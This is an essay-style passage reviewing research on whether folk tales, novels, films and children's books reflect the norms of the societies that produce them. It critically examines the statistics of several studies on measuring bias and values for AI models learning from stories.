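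People in a country with honest courts may trust each other because of the courts, whatever stories they heard as children. To account for this, Michalopoulos and Xue used the European Social Survey to compare immigrants' children who were born and live in the same European country, and so grew up under the same laws, but whose parents came from different places. Those whose parents came from countries where tricksters tend to fail in the folklore were more trusting, and the result hardly changed after the researchers controlled for age, sex, health and religion. They also had higher incomes, but that result was statistically significant only with those controls.

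This is good evidence that families pass something on, but weaker evidence that they do it through stories. Respondents were not asked which stories they had heard, and the study assigned each of them the folklore of their parents' country. Children can learn distrust just as well by watching their parents. The listed controls also leave out the parents' education and wealth.

#### Collectors, dates and borrowed motifs

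Michalopoulos and Xue note, among other limits of the catalogue, that many early collectors were missionaries or curious amateurs who decided whom to listen to and what to write down. Controlling for the year of first publication accounts for some of this, but not for what an individual missionary left out as too indecent.

The age of the stories is also uncertain. The median date of a people's earliest source is 1904, but the stories themselves may be far older. Research traces "Beauty and the Beast" and "Rumpelstiltskin" back between 2,500 and 6,000 years, so it is unclear whose norms a motif reflects. In many countries, women's work has changed enormously within a century, and a catalogue of old motifs cannot reflect that change.

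Peoples also borrow stories from each other. They tend to have somewhat more motifs about a feature of the landscape if their nearest neighbours do, even after accounting for their own surroundings. The local landscape still matters, so borrowing doesn't explain everything. But this check covered only geography, and a people could just as well have borrowed its trickster stories.

Berezkin recorded only motifs that occur in at least two traditions, because he wanted to trace how stories spread. This leaves out stories that only one people tells, which may include some of the best evidence of what sets that people apart. He also recorded only whether a motif is present, so a tale that every child knows counts the same as one that a visitor heard from a single old man.

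Finally, the study uses country averages. The researchers weighted each ethnic group's folklore by its share of the population, and gave countries such as the United States and Australia a blend of folklore from the places where their people's ancestors lived. They would have preferred to compare each ethnic group's stories with that group's level of trust, but no worldwide survey of ethnic groups exists.

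### Counting the words for values

The catalogue contains only short summaries, but *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Human Values, Morals, and Biases in Folk Tales* (Wu, Wang and Mihalcea, 2023) uses the full texts of 1,925 tales in English. The paper gives the number of cultures as 27, though its tables list 31, including "Africa". It uses a list of 1,267 words and phrases for 49 values to measure what share of each tale consists of terms for each value.

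The method is quick, but it detects which topics a tale mentions, not whether the tale approves of them. The most common value in the tales was "Social", whose words include "mother", "house" and "live". A tale about a mother who abandons her children in a house in the forest would score high on this value. Words for "Authority" in a similar list include "father", "master" and "servants", so a story in which servants rob their master scores as high as one in which they obey him.

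Wu and colleagues then tested whether the tales match what people value today. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz had surveyed teachers and students in 80 countries and scored each country on seven cultural orientations. *Hierarchy*, for example, is the acceptance of unequal roles, and *affective autonomy* is the pursuit of pleasant experiences. Nineteen of those countries were also in the folk tale collection. The researchers ranked these 19 countries by each orientation and by each of the 49 values in their tales, then calculated how well the rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

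Some of the correlations look sensible. Countries with more words for wealth in their tales tended to score higher on affective autonomy (0.65), and those with more words for marriage tended to score higher on hierarchy (0.52). But the strongest correlation, between hierarchy and words for respect, was negative (−0.77). Tales from more hierarchical countries tended to mention respect, honour and elders less. Wu and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the values in tales may not always align with those of the societies that tell them.

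Some of the correlations may be due to chance, because comparing 49 values with seven orientations produces 343 of them. Even if folk tales had nothing to do with modern values, about 5% of these, or 17, would pass the usual test of statistical significance. Wu and colleagues correct for this problem when they compare the tales of different cultures, but they report no significance tests for the comparison with Schwartz's survey.

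One can do a rough version of the test from their figures. With 19 countries, a correlation must be above about 0.46 or below −0.46 to pass the 5% level individually. Only three of the five highest positive correlations they list do, whereas chance alone should produce eight or nine that high. That expected number is approximate because the 343 pairs overlap a good deal, but there is no sign of an unusual number of positive matches.

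A strict correction for 343 tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.00015. The correlation of −0.77 has a p-value of about 0.0001 by the standard approximation, which falls just below that threshold. It is the only listed result that does, and its sign is the opposite of what the researchers expected.

Perhaps people in very hierarchical societies take deference for granted and don't mention it, just as people rarely write that bananas are yellow. That would be a real connection between stories and norms, but a learner that treated frequent mentions of respect as a sign of hierarchy would rank these countries in almost the reverse order. Alternatively, the pattern may come from who compiled the books. Some of the tales from China come from collections by Norman Hinsdale Pitman, an American teacher, and Richard Wilhelm, a German missionary. Outside the 19 countries, the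 researchers filled gaps with books such as *Australian Fairy Tales* by Atha Westbury, a colonial writer. Wu and colleagues' belief that all the compilers were professional folklorists who knew the cultures intimately seems to overstate their expertise.

The researchers also counted value words in 260 older novels from nine countries. Value words made up a smaller share of the text in novels than in folk tales in every country except Russia and Spain. If novelists are less explicit about values, tests on folk tales may make Riedl's proposal look better than it is.

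#### Ninety European fairy tales

Word counts can also make it seem that societies agree. Morollon Diaz-Faes, Ribeiro Murteira and Ruskov (2024), in *Values That Are Explicitly Present in Fairy Tales*, compared 30 tales each from Germany, Italy and Portugal, in English translations from the 1880s. They read the tales to check and correct their word lists, and found, for instance, that "faith" meant loyalty rather than piety in the Grimms' tales. Words they linked to benevolence and conformity were frequent in the tales from all three countries, which they see as a hint of a shared European memory.

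The most common word group in the study was "mother", which it assigned to benevolence. The study deliberately counted negative references too, giving "step mother" as an example. The tales in which Wilhelm Grimm turned cruel mothers into cruel stepmothers would therefore still have counted as expressing benevolence. Mothers and brothers presumably feature in fairy tales everywhere, so without tales from outside Europe we can't tell whether the shared values are specifically European.

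The differences they found are more interesting but rest on little material. Words for justice occurred 107 times in the German tales, 56 times in the Italian and 19 times in the Portuguese. Piety and empathy occurred in similar contexts in the Italian and Portuguese tales but not in the German ones. This difference might reflect Catholicism, but it might equally reflect the taste of three collectors, all of whom wanted to preserve a national heritage.

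### Rating what the hero does

Counting can't distinguish a faithful servant from a treacherous one, so *Probing Narrative Morals* (Mitran, Wu and Piper, 2025) used GPT-4o to answer 16 questions about the main character of each of 2,697 folktales from 55 countries. The questions, such as whether the character's actions show care for others or involve betraying someone, cover five areas of morality, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The model rated the relevance of each question from 1 to 5.

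To check the model, five North American students trained in literary studies answered the same questions for 50 of the stories. They agreed only modestly, scoring 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Morollon Diaz-Faes and colleagues note that Krippendorff called 0.667 the lowest conceivable limit for acceptable agreement. Mitran and colleagues reasonably reply that disagreement is normal when people interpret stories. But this means that the "moral content" of a tale depends partly on who is reading it, and all the human readers here were North American.

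GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the students' average at about 0.65 for care and fairness, but only 0.32 for authority and 0.36 for purity. The students also agreed least with one another about these two. Mitran and colleagues suspect that authority and purity depend more on local codes. If so, the method works worst for the norms on which societies are likely to differ most.

The models also rated the stories as having more moral content than the students did. The students considered most of the questions irrelevant to most stories. GPT-4o's ratings were 0.35 points higher than theirs on average, and those of Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, were 0.94 points higher. The researchers subtracted the average excess in each area before comparing regions. This corrects the overall level of the ratings, but not any tendency to overstate the moral content of some regions' tales more than others'.

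After the correction, the regions were more similar than different. Only about a third of the scores for particular regions and moral areas differed reliably from the world average. Asian and Slavic heroes scored higher on several virtues, and African and Oceanian heroes scored higher on several vices. A single dimension, roughly how well or badly the characters behave in general, accounted for two-thirds of the variation between regions.

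The similarity may be real, since every society needs its members to care for children and keep promises. But some of it may come from the method. The collection has 603 tales from Germanic countries and 500 from Asia, but only 76 from Africa, 78 from Oceania and 32 from South America. With so few tales from a region, even a large difference from the average may not be statistically detectable. Every tale was in English, and the same American model processed each one. Mitran and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about particular regions.

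They did not compare the tales with any survey of norms, so their study can't show that the two match. It is still relevant to Riedl's argument about admirable protagonists, because GPT-4o also rated how positively each story portrays its main character, from villain to hero. It rated about 55% of main characters as positive, 26% as neutral and the rest as negative. An agent that imitated the main characters of folktales would therefore often imitate someone the story doesn't portray as good.

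### Fiction as a record of change

According to *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust*, large international surveys of values began only in the 1970s. For earlier periods, researchers have to infer values from what people left behind, and fiction is one of the richest sources. But when researchers use stories as their evidence of a society's norms, they have nothing to compare the stories with.

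For *The cultural evolution of love in literary history*, Baumard and colleagues (2022) built a database of fiction from 19 regions, covering 3,800 years up to the early modern period. Romantic love became more prominent in fiction across Europe and Asia over the last thousand years, after earlier increases in ancient Greece, Rome and India. It was more prominent where economic development was higher. To test whether prosperity was the cause, they used the spread of the heavy plough in medieval Europe, which enriched some regions more than others for reasons unrelated to literature.

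This regularity would be hard to explain if fiction varied at random. But the study measures how much a culture values love by how much love appears in its fiction, so it assumes the match between stories and values that Riedl's proposal depends on.

In *Reproductive Strategies and Romantic Love in Early Modern Europe*, Martins and Baumard (2023) openly assume that stories reflect the values of the society that produces them. They analysed 847 English plays from 1550 to 1800, counting how often tender words such as "affection" and passionate words such as "desire" appeared near "love". They defend the assumption by citing research showing that people who enjoy romantic fiction today care more about their own romantic relationships. This supports a link between stories and the people who choose them, which is narrower than a link between stories and a whole society.

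They also cite evidence from outside fiction. In manuals of model letters, the share of women's love letters that referred to love rose from 12% in the early seventeenth century to 45% in the early eighteenth. Fewer than 10% of French couples seeking an annulment before the 1760s argued that a valid marriage required emotional attachment, but more than 40% did by the 1770s. The annulment arguments are especially valuable because they concern what a marriage *ought* to be, which is an injunctive norm.

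Fiction and norms both moved towards love, but apparently not at the same time. Love had been becoming more prominent in European fiction for centuries before French couples began to use it as an argument. For most of that time, as Martins and Baumard note, families arranged marriages for economic and social reasons. An agent that learned about marriage from medieval romances would have given a merchant's daughter advice that her parents, and perhaps she too, would have thought absurd.

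Stories may also reflect changes in values before politics does. *How to Develop Reliable Instruments to Measure the Cultural Evolution of Preferences* summarises an earlier study by Martins and Baumard, which found that words for cooperative and generous attitudes became more frequent in plays before the English and French revolutions. Higher living standards predicted the increase. If playwrights noticed a change in values before it reached parliaments, fiction would be a way to detect such changes early. But two revolutions are very few cases, and the English record breaks off in 1642, when Parliament closed the theatres as the civil war began.

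Changes in the stories can also have literary causes. Zhong, Thouzeau and Baumard, in *The evolution of romantic love in Chinese fiction*, start from the observation that love was especially prominent in Chinese fiction in four periods: in the short stories of the High Tang, the plays of the Yuan dynasty, the novels of the High Qing, and today's television series and web novels. Each peak occurred in a different kind of fiction, probably with a different audience. Love may have become more important to the Chinese in those periods, or new audiences may have brought their own tastes. Martins and Baumard studied only plays, partly to avoid this problem.

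Stories have also become more fictional over time. *The Epic of Gilgamesh* is set in a real city and is about a king people believed had existed. *Quantifying and explaining the rise of fiction* reports a steady increase since then in invented characters and settings, in both Western and non-Western works. A researcher who compares ancient stories with modern ones is therefore comparing texts that relate to real life in different ways.

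### Which norms leave a trace

Michalopoulos and Xue's less successful attempts help to show the limits of what folklore reveals about a society's values. Before they hired human readers, they used an algorithm to search thousands of words for those whose frequency in folklore best predicted a country's answers to surveys. It chose plausible words for risk-taking, such as "competition", but found none for readiness to retaliate and usually none for altruism. The words it chose for patience had no evident connection with the trait. For trust, it chose different words depending on which of two surveys the researchers used, and these words included "monthly" and "sting".

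The traits that do show up in stories tend to shape the plot. A storyteller can hardly avoid showing who catches the fish, rules the kingdom, stays at home or outwits the leopard. Patience and altruism may matter just as much to a society, but they don't require any particular kind of event. For the traits that show up, stories typically explain 10% to 25% of the differences between societies. The link is far weaker among individuals. An effect of 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations, as in the gender attitudes of immigrants' children, corresponds to about 1% or less of the differences between people.

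Most of the traits in these studies are also not injunctive norms. Women's participation in paid work is a behaviour, trust is largely an expectation about how others will behave, and willingness to take risks is a preference. Only two of the questions in Michalopoulos and Xue's tests with immigrants' children are about what people *ought* to do: whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, and whether women should be prepared to cut down on paid work for their family. Michalopoulos and Xue report some of their weakest links to stories for these two questions.

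None of these studies directly tests whether a society's stories match its norms. To do so, researchers would have to give a reader or a machine only one society's stories, ask it to predict what people there approve of, and compare the predictions with a survey of the same people. Liu and colleagues came closest with their film plots, but their annotators and GPT-4o already had a lot of information about the countries from other sources. The evidence therefore supports the weak reading of premise 1, that stories reflect their culture in some way, and partly measures the connection. It doesn't establish the strong reading, that protagonists behave as their society thinks people should.

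## When a pattern in stories is a bias and when it is a norm

A closer match between stories and norms would not always be welcome. If most people in a society think that a wife belongs in the kitchen, a machine that learns from stories matching that norm will learn the same view. A developer elsewhere will call those stories biased, even though they reflect the society accurately. The same developer will also call stories biased if they misrepresent the society by showing wives in kitchens when most wives have jobs.

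We can distinguish three complaints about patterns in stories. A *misstatement* is a false picture of how a group lives, and it is the only one of the three that is an error about the culture. An *unequal fact* is a true picture of a society in which groups live unequally. A *rejected norm* is a rule that the society held but that the people now judging the stories reject.

### Women at home in four societies

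Suppose a collection has 100 stories about wives, and in 90 of them the wife works only at home. Any of four societies could have produced this collection. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Society | Wives who work only at home | People who would blame a wife for taking a job | Kind of bias in the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | Misstatement |
| B | 90% | 5% | Unequal fact |
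| C | 90% | 80% | Unequal fact and rejected norm |
| D | 40% | 80% | Misstatement and rejected norm |

In society A, writers may have copied older books. In society B, employers hire only men, though nearly everyone thinks wives should be free to work. In society D, most wives have jobs because they need the money, but most people consider this shameful, and storytellers show families as they think families ought to be. Their stories misrepresent what wives do but accurately reflect what people think wives should do. Checking the stories against a census would reveal the inaccuracy but not the norm.

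A perfect learner, using censuses and surveys as well as stories, would make no mistakes about any society. It would discount what the stories from A and D suggest about wives' daily lives. But it would still learn that nine in ten wives in B stay at home, and an agent acting on this might assume that a married woman who telephones has no job. That assumption would usually be right, but it would insult the occasional caller who does have a job. The learner would also learn what people in C and D think, and an agent built to act on their values would advise a wife to turn down a job. Better learning doesn't help with either problem, so premise 3, that what a learner recovers is what people want it to act on, can fail even when the learning succeeds.

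### How researchers measure slant

The simplest measure is a count of characters. *A Moral- and Event-Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses this measure on 624 fairy tales in English from Project Gutenberg. A program identified the characters, assigned each a sex based on its pronouns, and found 4,405 male characters and 2,125 female ones.

A count shows who is present but not what they do. For that, the researchers listed the events each character takes part in and calculated an *odds ratio* for every kind of event:

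$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{m/(M-m)}{f/(F-f)}$$

Here m is the number of times the event happens to male characters and M is the total number of their events, while f and F are the same counts for female characters. A ratio above 1 means the event is more typical of men, and a ratio below 1 means it is more typical of women.

In the tales, male characters marry 223 times and female characters 195 times. The paper doesn't give the totals M and F, but we can do a similar calculation by counting characters instead of events, if we assume that nobody marries twice. The odds that a male character marries are then 223 to 4,182, or 0.053, and the odds for a female character are 195 to 1,930, or 0.101. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.53, so a female character's odds of marrying are nearly twice a male character's, even though more male characters marry.

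Zhou and colleagues count women's higher rate of marriage among the signs that the tales limit women to private life, but it could result simply from the tales having fewer women. Each fairy-tale wedding has one bride and one groom, so if a collection has half as many women as men, a woman is about twice as likely as a man to marry, whatever the storytellers think of marriage. A learner could still pick up this slant and associate women with marriage more than men. But the slant would come from making characters such as innkeepers and woodcutters men when they could have been women.

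A third measure uses a dictionary of verbs that Maarten Sap and colleagues compiled for a study of films. It marks whether a verb gives its subject *agency*, meaning the capacity to act, and whether it gives the subject *power* over someone or something else. "Appoint" gives its subject both, while "blush" suggests low agency. Zhou and colleagues looked up their events in the dictionary and noticed that "bake" also scores high for both, so a story in which a woman does nothing but bake would count as a story about a powerful woman.

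Researchers can also measure slant with word vectors like those that matched story events to Quixote's actions. The *association test* takes a set S of occupations such as "captain", "architect" and "boss", and a set T of occupations such as "nurse", "librarian" and "homemaker". For each occupation c, it measures how much closer c is to male words than to female words, and then compares the two sets:

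$$g(c)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in \text{male}}\cos(c,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in \text{female}}\cos(c,b)$$

$$\text{score}=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{s\in S}\,g(s)-\operatorname*{mean}_{t\in T}\,g(t)}{\text{standard deviation of }g\text{ over }S\cup T}$$

A score of 0 means no difference, and a positive score means that captains and bosses are closer to men than nurses and librarians are.

These measures use only the text, so they can't distinguish a misstatement from an accurate depiction of inequality or a rejected norm. Identifying a misstatement requires a record of how people lived, and identifying a norm requires evidence of what they approved of.

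### Spinning, shooting and weeping in fairy tales

In the events with the most lopsided odds ratios, female characters spin, comb, bake and lament, while male characters shoot, hit, judge and appoint. Women in the societies that told these tales did spin and bake, so much of this pattern probably reflects real inequality, and some may also reflect rejected norms. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the tales with any record of women's lives, so their figures show that the tales are slanted but not what kind of slant it is.

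Some of their more striking claims are weakly supported. They write that before marrying, women weep and men kill, but the five most typically male events they list before a wedding are "know", "say", "get", "come" and "read". They also grouped events into broad types such as attacks, elections and births. Eighteen of the twenty types they list as most typical of women are also in their list of twenty for men, so the two lists differ mainly in order.

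A single ratio can also hide differences within a story. *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (2023) divides each character's events into a beginning, a middle and an end. Events typical of women are most common at the beginning, while events typical of men are about equally common throughout. Possessing something is no more typical of one sex than the other, but many of the events just before it are more typical of one sex.

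To measure moral content, Zhou and colleagues used a dictionary that gives each word a probability of belonging to each of the five moral areas in Mitran and colleagues' study, with "sanctity" in place of "purity". Sentences about female characters scored higher for care, loyalty and sanctity, and sentences about male characters scored higher for fairness and authority. The differences are tiny. Care averaged 0.111 for female characters and 0.109 for male ones, and even the largest difference, for sanctity, is below 4%. With 6,530 characters, even very small differences can be statistically significant. When they scored only the events, not the surrounding words, only the difference in loyalty remained.

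The dictionary also combines each virtue with its opposite. "Kill" has a 40% probability of belonging to care, because the people who labelled the source texts treated care and harm as one topic. A high care score can therefore mean that a character is kind or that someone has been harmed. Separate scores for how positive the language is help somewhat, and these were slightly higher for female characters on care and fairness.

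#### The comparison with Hofstede's scores

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the slant varies with culture. Only 161 of the tales were labelled with a culture. These were Norwegian, Chinese, Native American, Swedish, Japanese, Scottish or Irish, with 15 to 33 tales from each. The researchers correlated the differences between male and female characters with the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's six scores for national cultures. For example, *power distance* is how much people with less power accept inequality, and *uncertainty avoidance* is how little a society tolerates ambiguity.

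They found that male characters were more associated with fairness and authority in cultures with high power distance. Female characters were more associated with those same two values in individualist cultures and in *indulgent* cultures, which let people satisfy their desires freely. Female characters were also more associated with care and sanctity in cultures with high uncertainty avoidance.

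With only seven cultures, these findings are hardly independent. China and Japan have the two highest scores for power distance and the two lowest for individualism and indulgence, so a single difference between their 47 tales and the rest could produce all the results on fairness and authority. Japan scores 92 for uncertainty avoidance and no other culture scores above 50, so the result on care and sanctity may be due to just 19 Japanese tales.

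The researchers report no link between Hofstede's *masculinity* score and the portrayal of either sex, although one might expect this score to matter most because it measures a society's preference for achievement and assertiveness over modesty and caring. Norway and Sweden score 8 and 5, and the other five cultures score between 62 and 95.

They also gave the Scottish tales the United Kingdom's scores and the Native American tales those of the United States, which they concede is hardly good practice. The tales have no publication dates, and all are in English, so a translator may have added or removed some of the slant. Even a strong correlation would only have connected old tales with modern populations. The link Michalopoulos and Xue found between folklore and women's present position has the same gap in time, but it rests on hundreds of traditions.

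### Sons, skin and dowries in Bollywood

Recent films are easier to check against the facts than fairy tales are. *Gender bias, social bias, and representation* (Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell, 2021) draws on English subtitles for 700 films from Bollywood, the Hindi film industry in Mumbai, and 700 from Hollywood. These were each industry's 100 highest-grossing films of each decade from 1950 to 2020.

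About one Bollywood film in ten includes a birth, and the researchers counted the lines of dialogue that give the baby's sex. Boys accounted for 74% of these lines in films from 1950 to 1969, 76% from 1970 to 1999, and 55% from 2000 on. In India's 2011 census, about 52% of children up to the age of six were boys (914 girls for every 1,000 boys).

The older films therefore overstate how many babies were boys, but as in society D, they are probably right about which babies families hoped for. Social scientists have thoroughly documented this preference for sons. The recent films are close to the census, but the census figure was itself the most unequal on record for young children, because some parents had aborted or neglected daughters. A learner that relied on the recent films would conclude that the preference for sons had nearly gone.

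These percentages rest on few births. One film in ten amounts to 20 or 30 films in each period, so part of the fall may be due to chance. The method also misses anything the characters don't say, such as a brief, wordless daydream in *Dhoom 2* (2006) in which a man imagines having four children, all sons, with a woman he has met.

The association test gives a less clear result. In the 2021 preprint *Gender Bias, Social Bias and Representation*, Bollywood's score falls from 0.60 in the oldest films to 0.54 in the newest, and Hollywood's falls from 0.46 to 0.41. When the researchers swapped the pronouns at random, the score dropped to about 0.02, so the slant comes from the films. But Hollywood action films score 0.59 and Hollywood romances 0.08, a gap more than three times as large as the one between Bollywood and Hollywood in any period. Both genres come from the same country and decades,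 so they can't both accurately record who does what work there.

A lower bias score does not necessarily mean a more accurate portrayal either. In 2017–18, 21% of Indian women were in the labour force, compared with 47% worldwide, and their participation had fallen sharply during decades of economic growth. If anything, actual inequality grew as the films became less slanted.

Khadilkar and colleagues also tried to measure norms directly, by fine-tuning BERT on the films and having it fill the gap in "A woman should be a ___ by occupation." After training on the oldest Bollywood films, its top answers were "prostitute", "servant", "woman" and "slave". After training on the newest, they were "doctor", "woman", "servant" and "lawyer". The test can't have measured what people thought was right, since hardly anyone in the India of the 1950s thought that women ought to be prostitutes. The model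 presumably supplied words that the films use for women, regardless of the "should". The test itself therefore confuses descriptive norms with injunctive ones.

With the same method, BERT's top answer for the skin a beautiful woman should have was "fair" after training on old or new films from either industry, and "soft" without this training. For recent Bollywood films, however, "fair" beat "tanned" by only 8.2% to 8.1%. Better evidence is that "fair" was among the words closest to "beautiful" in all three periods of Bollywood. This is a rejected norm, or at least a rejected standard of beauty, and census data could not disprove it.

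Dowries show that stories can depict an unequal practice without endorsing it as a norm. India banned dowries in 1961, but many families still pay them, so a film that includes one reflects a real practice. The words closest to "dowry" include "money", "jewellery" and "loan" in the older films, and "guts", "refused", "divorce" and "trouble" in the newer ones. The newer films still show dowries but seem to portray them more critically. A learner that registered only the presence of dowries would miss this change.

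The researchers classified 437 surnames from the dialogue by religion. The mix was close to the census, with slightly too few Muslims. Many of the doctors had surnames associated with Brahmins, the highest Hindu caste. The films may misrepresent the profession or accurately reflect its inequality, and one can't tell which without figures for real doctors. Three states in India's north-east aren't mentioned in any of the 700 films.

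Stories can also make a society look better than it is. India's film certification board can remove offensive material or ban a film outright. In newer films, words such as "ruthless" and "traitor" appear close to the names of the two largest religious communities, Hindus and Muslims, but not "terrorists", which earlier researchers had found on social media. A model trained on these films would represent relations between the communities as better than they are, but few developers would want to correct that error by adding the abuse the films leave out.

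### Heads and words in children's books

Riedl mentioned children's books as a source that spells out what adults take for granted. *What We Teach About Race and Gender* (Adukia, Eble and colleagues, 2021) used image recognition and text analysis to study American children's books that had won or been shortlisted for any of 19 awards. It singled out books recognised by the Newbery and Caldecott awards, which are for literary or artistic merit in general, because so many children read them. Readers in one large library system borrowed these books four times as often as other children's books.

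According to the publisher's summary, *Children's books are still whiter and more male than US society* (2023), 2% of the characters pictured in these books between 1923 and 2019 were Black and 4% were Latinx. The summary compares these figures with present population shares of 13.6% and 19%, which exaggerates the gap because the Latinx share in particular was much lower for most of the century. The software was also trained to recognise race from photographs, whereas most of the pictures are illustrations. Still, 2% is far too low for any decade, so the books give an inaccurate picture of who lives in the United States.

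Adukia and colleagues also found that the books show children with lighter skin than adults. Nobody had been looking for this misstatement, and there is no established biological reason for the difference. Illustrators may be using brightness to suggest innocence. If so, the error would come from an association between light skin and goodness, which many people would find more troubling than the error itself.

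Women and girls appear more often in the books' pictures than in their text, so a system that learned from the text alone would encounter a more male set of characters than a child who also looks at the pictures. But a low count doesn't always indicate low regard. The books also contain fewer children than adults, which probably doesn't mean that children's writers think little of children.

*Sixty years of gender representation in children's books* also reports too many male protagonists throughout 1960 to 2020, although the gap narrowed considerably. *Gender Roles in Chinese Children's Picture Books* summarises research that found the same imbalance in titles, protagonists and illustrations. Some of the slant comes from the person reading aloud. Mothers and children both tend to call an animal "he" when the book doesn't give its sex.

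The wording of stories can be slanted even when their characters are balanced. *What might books be teaching young children about gender?* (Lewis, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues) examines 247 popular books for children up to five, about 200,000 words in all. The main characters were all male in 94 of the books and all female in 48. The researchers had 339 adults rate 2,373 of the words from very masculine to very feminine. The adults rated words for affection, school and food as feminine, and words for tools, vehicles and professions as masculine. Books about girls contained slightly more of the feminine words, even after the researchers excluded names, pronouns and words such as "mother".

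An average of single words ignores context, so "brave" counts the same in "Sally is brave" and "Sally is not brave". The researchers therefore had other adults read 45 of the books and describe the characters. These readers were more than twice as likely to use "playful" or "fun" for male characters as for female ones, and the reverse was true of "caring" and "quiet".

Lewis and colleagues then ran a version of the association test on four stereotypes. Three were present in the children's books, which associated women with family and men with careers, women with language and men with mathematics, and women with art and men with mathematics. All three were stronger there than in an equally large sample of adult fiction. The fourth stereotype, that women are good and men are bad, was not stronger in the children's books.

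Both sets of books come largely from the same society, so the difference suggests that children's books exaggerate, which would make part of the slant a misstatement. The difference may also reflect the books' ages. The adult fiction dates from 1990 to 2017, while some of the children's books are from the early twentieth century and have stayed in print. The inequality in those older books may have been accurate when they were written and become a misstatement as society changed.

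Judging by customer reviews, parents read the more feminine books mainly to girls and the more masculine ones mainly to boys. So children mostly encounter stereotypes about their own sex, whereas training a machine on all 247 books would expose it to both sets. The researchers did not test what children learn from the books, as Carnegie Mellon University acknowledged in its account of the study.

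### The good mother

For some roles, the distinction between bias and norm seems artificial. A story that praises a mother for giving up her job to nurse a sick child conveys that sick children need care, that caring for them is worth a sacrifice, and that the mother should make it. The people who told the story probably did not hold these as three separate beliefs. For them, a good mother was a woman who fulfilled a mother's duties, which differed from a father's, rather than a good parent who happened to be the one usually at home.

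If a developer keeps the norm of care but removes the reference to mothers, the remaining norm is that a good parent nurses a sick child. This may well be a better norm, but perhaps nobody in that society held it, in which case the machine hasn't learned it from them. What mothers do and what people think they should do also reinforce each other. People expect mothers to be at home because most of them are, they blame a mother who isn't partly because she has defied that expectation, and the blame keeps other mothers at home. Someone who classifies the expectation as a stereotype and the blame as a norm has arguably misdescribed both.

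This seems right about how people come to hold such beliefs. But it may still be possible to tell the parts apart by changing a single detail of a case and seeing whether people's judgements change. Suppose researchers ask people in one society whether they would blame a parent in two situations. The answers are invented.

| The parent | Would blame a mother | Would blame a father |
|---|---|---|
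| leaves a sick child alone to go to a party | 95% | 94% |
| works in another city all week while the other parent looks after the child | 70% | 15% |

People in this society think that both parents must make sure a sick child is cared for, but that only mothers must stay at home. If the answers in the bottom row had been 15% for both parents, people would still expect mothers to stay at home, but no rule would require it. A census could show how many mothers are in fact at home. These three results can occur in any combination, so the fact, the expectation and the rule are distinct even if nobody in the society separates them.

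The test is not enough to decide what to do with the rule about mothers. The 70% figure is a sound measure of what people in the society think, and a larger survey would only make it more precise.

A learner that has only stories may not be able to run the test, because it needs stories that put a father in the mother's place. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of American picture books from 1995 to 1999 in which men appeared in 25 roles and women in 14. The men seldom looked after children and never did housework, so a learner couldn't tell from those books how their writers would have judged a father who did.

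## What language models take on from the stories they are trained on

Training on stories can change how a language model describes people, how it treats them, or both. For example, a model trained on picture books in which men never do housework might associate women with kitchens but still give the same household advice to everyone who asks. Most research on stereotypes has measured how models describe people. Researchers have only recently tested whether a model also starts to behave like the characters in its stories, which is relevant to whether it has adopted a value or can only describe it.

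### Associations from bestselling novels

The association test that researchers ran on Bollywood films and children's books comes from a 2017 study by Aylin Caliskan and colleagues, who applied it to word vectors trained on a huge collection of web pages. Men's names were closer to words for careers, and women's names to words for family. Names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans.

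Models have changed a lot since then, but they still make associations of this kind. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) compared how models judge Straattaal, a street language of young people from many backgrounds, with how they judge another variety of Dutch. Most of the models rated the two varieties, on average, more than 40 points apart on social class. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated them 23 points apart on gender.

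These associations could come from any part of a training corpus. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) studied what novels contribute in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*. They collected 593 bestsellers from 1950 to 2019 and fine-tuned three models separately on each decade's books. Each model then continued short scenes, such as one that begins "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times each, and GPT-4 sorted the continuations. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3, a model from Meta.

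| Continuation | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CEO is a woman | 8% | 4% | 8% | 4% | 12% | 12% | 22% |
| The CEO is a man | 60% | 50% | 62% | 62% | 36% | 36% | 42% |
| A woman is engaged to a woman | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 10% | 12% |
| The mathematician is Black | 28% | 26% | 28% | 22% | 28% | 14% | 6% |
| The person defacing a monument is Muslim | 22% | 34% | 18% | 36% | 26% | 38% | 48% |

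The researchers connect the rise in female CEOs in the 1990s with third-wave feminism, but the rise was from two women to six in 50 continuations. They connect the rise in Muslim vandals in the 2000s with the September 11 attacks, but the figure had risen more between the 1970s and the 1980s. The slow trends, such as the increase in same-sex engagements, are more convincing than any single jump.

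Some of the answers can't have come from the novels alone. The model trained on 1950s bestsellers produced more Black mathematicians than white ones (28% to 20%), which is surely not how those books portrayed the profession. When Madhusudan and colleagues tried to run a word-vector test on the same books, they found that CEOs don't appear in them at all. The model must have drawn on what it had learned in pretraining.

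After fine-tuning, the three models gave similar results, making the nurse a woman in 69% to 73% of continuations and the CEO a man in 47% to 53%. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the books matter more than the model. That is plausible, but most nurses are women, and a model would learn that from almost any corpus. The models had probably also been trained on many of the novels before fine-tuning, since 59% to 92% of each decade's titles are in Books3, a collection widely used in pretraining.

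So novels do shift a model's associations, though this method measures the shift only roughly. A model that writes a fictional vandal as Muslim is describing a scene, and sentence completions don't test whether it would also treat a Muslim user with suspicion.

### Helpers who turn harmful when insulted

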